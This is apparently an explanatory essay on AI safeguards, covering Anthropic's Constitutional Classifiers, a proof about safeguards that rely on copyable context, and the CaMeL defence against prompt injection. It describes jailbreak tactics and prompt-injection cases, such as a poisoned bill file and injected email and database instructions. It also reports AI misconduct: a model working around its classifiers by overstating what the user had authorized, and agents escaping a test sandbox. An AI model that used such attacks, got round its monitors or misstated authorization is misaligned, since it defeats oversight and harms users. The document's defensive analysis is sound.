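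Delaying a release can also reduce safety. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that developers who want downloadable weights increasingly start with Chinese models, which independent testers have found easier to jailbreak than American ones. It proposes that American companies publish capable weights on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. If a comparable model is already available, withholding another one protects few people and mostly sends users elsewhere. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for the first developer whose model would cross a dangerous threshold, because every later developer can argue that a comparable model is already available.

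## Classifiers that run beside the model: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A developer that keeps its weights private can put another program between the model and the user without changing the model. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor a conversation as it happens and stop it when it reaches forbidden subjects.

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain that making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and that an untrained person would need detailed, correct help with nearly all of them. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is therefore much less dangerous than a universal one, which works on every question. In their example, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each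 of ten independent steps would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time. Real steps are not independent and partial answers also help, so the example only illustrates why the team concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned such lists into training data:

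1. *Write examples.* A version of Claude without refusal training wrote questions covering both lists, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. *Vary them.* Software translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. *Invent attacks.* A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaks produced new ones.
4. *Add ordinary text.* Harmless questions and answers taught the classifiers what to leave alone.

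Anthropic used the data to fine-tune two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. After each token the model writes, the output classifier reads the answer so far and estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Refusal training, by contrast, acts mostly on a reply's first few words.

### What the attackers managed

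Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, and the team estimates that they spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give to count. The best reports often succeeded by exploiting the automated grader. Some relied on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, and others relied on very long answers that collected points through volume.

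But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a cheaper version to guard against chemical weapons questions and tested it with machine-generated jailbreaks. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within sampling error, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False alarms rose more on chemistry questions. A version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

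In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a classifier-guarded Claude for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for the first five days. In the last two days, four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

Breaking the demonstration was easier than a real attack would be. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only by trying the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them after seeing which attacks worked. Still, the universal jailbreak showed that the earlier result depended on who was attacking and which version of the classifiers they attacked.

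### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not see.

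These tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this general kind and to 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that somebody might find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it to screen everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. This first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one only leads to a closer check that the user never notices.

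In the final version the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway:

z = w · a + b.

Here a is the list of the model's activations at the current token, w holds one learned number for each activation, b is a constant, and a high z means the exchange looks harmful. To keep one odd word from triggering a block, the team trained the probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens. They also focused the training on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, since a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

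Earlier studies had found that a jailbroken model's activations can still indicate that a request is harmful while the model complies, and the probe uses that information. The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the two together stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It shows compute as a percentage of what the earlier pair of classifiers used.

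| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the earlier system were universal, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final one.

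The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in security. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series. Their headline comparison of refusal rates, 0.05% against 0.38% in the 2025 study, overstates the improvement, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

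According to a footnote, expert attackers outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. "None found" therefore covers only several hundred thousand attempts by one group of people. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) also found that layered safeguards that stopped every standard attack on a set of very dangerous requests could still fail most of the time against an attack designed for layered safeguards.

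### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a classifier under pressure. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Three days later the US government put the model under export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

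It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day.

Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed little, because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is the company's own account of an episode that took its best model off the market, though others can easily check the claim. Anthropic attributes the bypass to its classifiers deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. It says a minor jailbreak gets an attacker answers to requests within this "safety margin", but not to the dangerous requests beyond it.

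Outside testers have mostly agreed that the safeguards are strong. Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's test in July also produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

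### One set of weights, two products

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, a provider can sell the same model with different protections. In June, Anthropic offered one model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders as Mythos 5. It did so again on September 1, when it put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

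Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the pair as two configurations with identical weights. On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for hacking and passes what it flags to a separate classifier, and their combined results determine whether to block. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The biology safeguards also send blocked requests to a less capable model, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists.

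In a test built on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic did not report a figure for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers were triggered on every hacking test, which left it performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Both products use the same weights. The provider can therefore give users different access to a model's skills, much as Multics gave its users different access to a file.

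The provider can also change what the classifiers allow. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps people who own the code, but not in compiled programs, which more often helps intruders. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to this change, so some of the improvement comes from a looser rule rather than a more accurate classifier.

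### What an attacker can copy

The provider of Mythos 5.1 sells it only to vetted customers, and so relies on knowing who is asking. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a paper from July 2026, proves that for some tasks nothing can replace this knowledge. For example, a company's security tester and an intruder may both want an analysis of the same flaw. The intruder can send the same request as the tester, claim the same job and give the same answers to any follow-up question. A safeguard based only on the conversation must then treat the two alike, however good its classifier is.

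The proof starts from a menu of possible answers. Each answer a has a value u_B(a) to the legitimate user and a value u_M(a) to the attacker, both between 0 and 1. The provider chooses how often to give each answer, μ(a), and wants legitimate users to get a value of at least q on average. The least help it can give an attacker is then

Γ(q) = the smallest possible Σ μ(a) u_M(a), provided that Σ μ(a) u_B(a) ≥ q.

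With made-up values for the example, the menu might look like this:

| Answer | Value to the tester | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on limiting the damage | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of what causes the flaw | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Working exploit | 1.0 | 0.95 |

If the provider wants testers to get a benefit of 0.7, the policy that benefits intruders least is to give the explanation every time, which gives intruders 0.4. Mixing refusals with exploits, or advice with exploits, gives intruders more for the same benefit to testers.

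Asking more questions doesn't lower this floor, because an attacker who behaves exactly like a tester produces the same conversations and receives the same answers with the same probabilities. Any policy worth 0.7 to the tester is therefore worth at least 0.4 to the attacker. The provider can reach the floor by ignoring the conversation and always using the best mix. Looking across many sessions doesn't help either, because the floors add up. A model therefore can't be useful for such tasks, reliably safe, and open to everyone all at once.

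A provider can get below the floor only with evidence that attackers cannot copy and that predicts what the person will do with the answer. Let β be the most help the provider will tolerate giving an attacker, d how well the evidence separates the two groups (from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly), and η how far the attacker falls short of copying everything else. Then it must be true that

β + d + η ≥ Γ(q).

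In the example, a provider that wants to cut intruders from 0.4 to 0.1, against attackers who copy perfectly, needs d to be at least 0.3. With equal numbers of testers and intruders, the credential must let someone tell them apart at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even that may not be enough. To give attackers no help, the provider needs credentials that some legitimate users have and no attacker can get, and it must refuse everyone else. A stolen account or a dishonest employee of a vetted company breaks that condition.

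The proof holds for any safeguard that relies only on what users type, including refusal training. How much it matters in practice depends on how high the floor is, which nobody has measured for a real product. The paper acknowledges that a floor above zero may still be small. The proof also assumes that the attacker can imitate a professional, which many can't do. But the assumption is plausible, since Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had misused Claude by splitting up their task and claiming to work for a legitimate security organization.

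The floor also depends on how much the public needs the answers. Hardly anybody has a good reason to ask a chatbot how to purify a nerve agent, so a provider can refuse everyone with little harm to legitimate users. That may be why Anthropic's weapons classifiers can refuse as few as one request in 2,000. But programmers look for flaws in code every day, so refusing those requests frustrates them, while answering can help intruders. Anthropic refuses some of these requests, answers others, and checks credentials for the rest.

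### Who can change the classifier

Users of Claude are subjects in the 1972 sense, and they cannot access the constitution, the classifiers' weights or the blocking threshold. Anthropic can change all three without retraining Claude, as it did in June. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can fix it for every customer at once.

The classifier's working state is less well protected. The classifier computes its score from text that the attacker wrote, so a clever prompt can lower the score, just as it can stop a model from refusing. The classifier has the advantage of doing only one job and producing only a score. An attacker must also get the model to comply, using the same text that gets past the classifier.

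A check must also run every time. The probe screens all traffic but passes only about 5.5% to the second stage, so nothing re-examines in real time what the probe misses. Sharma and colleagues found a simpler failure during the trial of their prototype. One participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Ordinary testing can find and fix this kind of mistake.

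Constitutional Classifiers cannot meet the panel's remaining requirement, that people can analyze the whole mechanism. The probe reads activations produced by billions of weights, and nobody can work out in advance which texts will produce which activations. The probe itself is small. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, it would have about 188,000 learned numbers, which at one byte each would take up less than a third of the space of the Multics supervisor. The separate classifier is itself a language model, so it is also too complex to analyze fully.

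The operator can turn the protection off. Anthropic ran its hacking tests of Mythos 5.1 through its ordinary programming interface with the safeguards off. This is the right way to measure what the model can do, but it also shows that the safeguards can be turned off by changing settings. A customer may also control part of the mechanism. Anthropic plans a system for businesses that keeps data in cloud storage the customer controls. If the monitoring relies on those records, then by Tinto's reading of the 1972 requirement, the customer must not be able to alter them.

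A model working as an agent with tools can also work around the classifiers itself. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model doing this, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Together with some other workarounds, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A filter built to catch forbidden subjects is poorly suited to policing an agent's actions, which permission checks handle more directly.

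Publishing a model's weights removes all of this protection, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the probe and the classifier. If someone stole and published the weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share, anyone could download the model that Anthropic now reserves for vetted customers.

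## Permission checks on what an agent does: CaMeL

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to send an email, move money or change a file. It can do harm through its actions as well as its words. Actions are easier to control than words because each one goes through ordinary software, which a developer can program to check the action first.

Agents also face an attack in which the user does nothing wrong. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of somebody who emails an assistant and tells it to forward all its owner's mail to a third party. The assistant has to read the email to do its job. It may then obey the email, because the model receives both the email and the user's orders as text, with no reliable separation. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is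 "indirect" when the instructions are in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

Most defenses work on the model or its input. Developers mark outside text as untrusted, filter out anything that looks like an instruction, or train the model to give the user's orders priority. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods generally depend on learned behavior and give no hard guarantee. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, instead keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

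### Paying a bill

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail. In a made-up example of how they work together, a user tells an agent to pay the bill in bill.txt. An attacker has replaced the account number in the file with their own and added a sentence telling the agent to change the user's banking password.

1. *The plan.* A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the file. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

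```
text = read_file("bill.txt")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount", text)
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

2. *The reading.* An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It reads the file, stores the text and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. *The extraction.* The interpreter passes the text to a second model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. The planted sentence may fool this model, but all the model can do is return an account number and an amount.
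4. *The tags.* The interpreter tags both values as untrusted too, because they came from the file.
5. *The check.* Before it sends any money, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the values and their tags. The function answers "allow" or "deny" and gives a reason.

The attempt to change the password fails because the plan contains no such step, and the planning model never reads the sentence with that instruction. The false account number gets into a planned step, so only the policy can stop the payment. In CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, the example rule for payments forbids untrusted data in the recipient or the amount. Under that rule, the interpreter refuses the payment.

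The rule would also block payment of a genuine bill, since it checks only where the account number came from. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it.

Tags also record who may read a value. For example, if only the user and the invited guests may read a calendar entry, a policy could block an email that would send its details to anyone else.

### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

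Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, with planted attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the policies on and off. Each task was run three times without an attack and then with nine different attacks. Some attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column leaves them out.

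| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of tasks solved nearly in half. Most of the protection came from the fixed plan, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the plan should never contain. The policies probably matter more than this test suggests, since an attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to corrupt the values in a planned step. The figures for tasks solved are rough, because with only 16 tasks the margin of error on a 37.5% success rate is about 27 percentage points either way.

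Other tests give different figures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and it solved 49. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks and blocked all 629 attacks. The paper's own system solved 59 tasks and let four attacks through.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL, using five models on industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent gives work to several specialists. They left the policies off. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%.

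Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL fixes the plan before reading any data. An ordinary agent can change its plan after reading a result. With CaMeL, if a specialist can't find records for the requested dates and returns those for nearby dates, the program may continue with the wrong records. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to the tool descriptions.

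CaMeL also makes the agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o on the median AgentDojo task, an agent with CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

A fixed plan limits an agent more when it works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for whatever might appear on the screen, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans had 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

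### The 1972 requirements

The 1972 panel required a mechanism that its subjects could not change, that ran on every access, and that people could examine completely. The subjects here are the attacker who plants the text and also the agent, if the developer doesn't trust it.

| Part of CaMeL | What it is | Can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model and quarantined model | Learned weights | Not fully |
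| Plan | A short program, written for each request | Yes, before it runs |
| Interpreter and its tags | Ordinary code and the data it keeps | Yes |
| Policies | Ordinary code | Yes |

**Tamperproof.** Planted text cannot rewrite the interpreter or the policies, and the quarantined model has no tool for doing so. CaMeL's policies can decide from tags that the interpreter assigns, whereas a learned classifier has to judge the attacker's text. The tags can still be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that putting an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted. As with the forged identity record in Multics, the policy would then apply its rule correctly to false information.

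**Always invoked.** Within a single agent, every tool call in the plan goes through the interpreter. But a team of agents can fail even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked such a team to email a summary of job applicants to a coworker, after planting an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to a third agent, which sent the notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as instructions from its user and added an email to the outside address.

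Their fix passes outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models can't read. It stopped every attack in their tests and lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

Many agents in use don't run every action through a single permission check. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that the checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could use the command line to make a change that its file tool had refused. A check outside the model is therefore not enough if the agent can bypass it.

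**Small enough to examine.** CaMeL's policies are easy to read. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues print a three-line policy that allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. The interpreter is harder to examine. Garby and colleagues say that its rules for tracking data exist only as Python code, which is difficult to audit, and that nobody has proved them sound.

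They found a kind of leak that researchers have known about for decades. In simplified form, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the flag as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof of security. With GPT-5.2 it solved 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on, and it blocked all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It does so well partly because the planning model can declare, before reading any outside data, that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular step. The proof does not cover what an attacker can do with that value.

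### What the checks miss

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and checks only tool calls. If a user asks how to make a poison and the agent answers in its reply, CaMeL does not check the answer against any policy. *Kairos* (2026), which describes another monitor for agents, also leaves harmful replies out of its scope. Refusal training and classifiers have to handle these replies.

A permission check also can't stop a harmful action that its policy allows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, describes a case in which Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out. Its developers had exempted one network command that looked harmless, and an injected instruction got Claude Code to leak secrets with it.

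Some rules are also hard to express one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules for an agent that responds to security alerts. One requires a human to approve cutting a computer off from the network. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of seven plans that broke these rules, while CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before running it, caught all seven. The researchers chose rules whose violations they expected CaMeL to miss, so the comparison shows a type of gap but doesn't measure how often it matters.

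The policy sometimes permits a wrong action. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with their own payment request. The false and genuine contents get the same tags because they come from the same place, so a rule about origins must either block both payments or allow both. The two attacks that beat Garby and colleagues' system were of this kind.

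Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem on web pages. A plan may include a branch for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement can imitate such a notice. The agent then clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site, even though it followed its plan exactly.

If the system asks the user to decide, the protection depends on the user's attention. TechSpot notes that frequent prompts could frustrate users, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve a request they don't understand. In the bill example, the user would have to notice that the plumber's account number was wrong, and few people know that number by heart.

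### Whether enforcement must sit outside the model

In 2026 several researchers argued that developers should treat the model in an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two main reasons. First, attackers have repeatedly got past defenses that rely on a model's own behavior, in image recognition and later in language models. Second, a model that decides its own permissions must interpret instructions whose meaning depends on context, so its decisions are not reliable.

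Rules outside the model also make progress easier to check. If a developer narrows the set of permitted actions, everything that was blocked before stays blocked, as long as the enforcement works. Retraining a model does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues add that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of the 1972 requirements.

One objection to permission checks is that nobody can list every harmful action in advance. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out that an agent can combine its tools in any order, which makes its behavior hard to describe beforehand. Whether a message is "harmful" or a document "sensitive" depends on the circumstances, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages can't express such judgments. *Kairos* describes the result as a choice between refusing legitimate work and letting attacks through. A developer could have another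 language model write or apply the policies, but that brings back the unpredictability that the outside check was meant to remove.

The model's trained judgment therefore still matters for everything the policy permits, and that judgment has improved. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 but never in 949 attempts with GPT-5.5. They caution that stronger attacks might have worked, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

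Supporters of outside enforcement mostly want it in addition to training. The Next Web, which argues that a small policy engine should approve each action, still calls alignment necessary. The two methods suit different actions. Fixed rules work well for payments, password changes and file sharing, because a developer can name these actions in advance and the wrong outcome is clear. They do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong paragraph or sending a customer a misleading answer, because any useful policy has to let the agent edit documents and write to customers.

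In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, with no outside attacker directing them. A check outside the model must therefore also hold against the model itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes it a general requirement that agents' security mechanisms keep working even if the model is compromised.

CaMeL's tags help less against a planning model that misbehaves on its own. For example, CaMeLoT treats any value that the planning model writes directly into its program as trusted, so CaMeLoT's payment rule would let the model send money to an account it chose itself. Preventing this requires a policy about the action itself, such as a list of approved payees or a spending limit.
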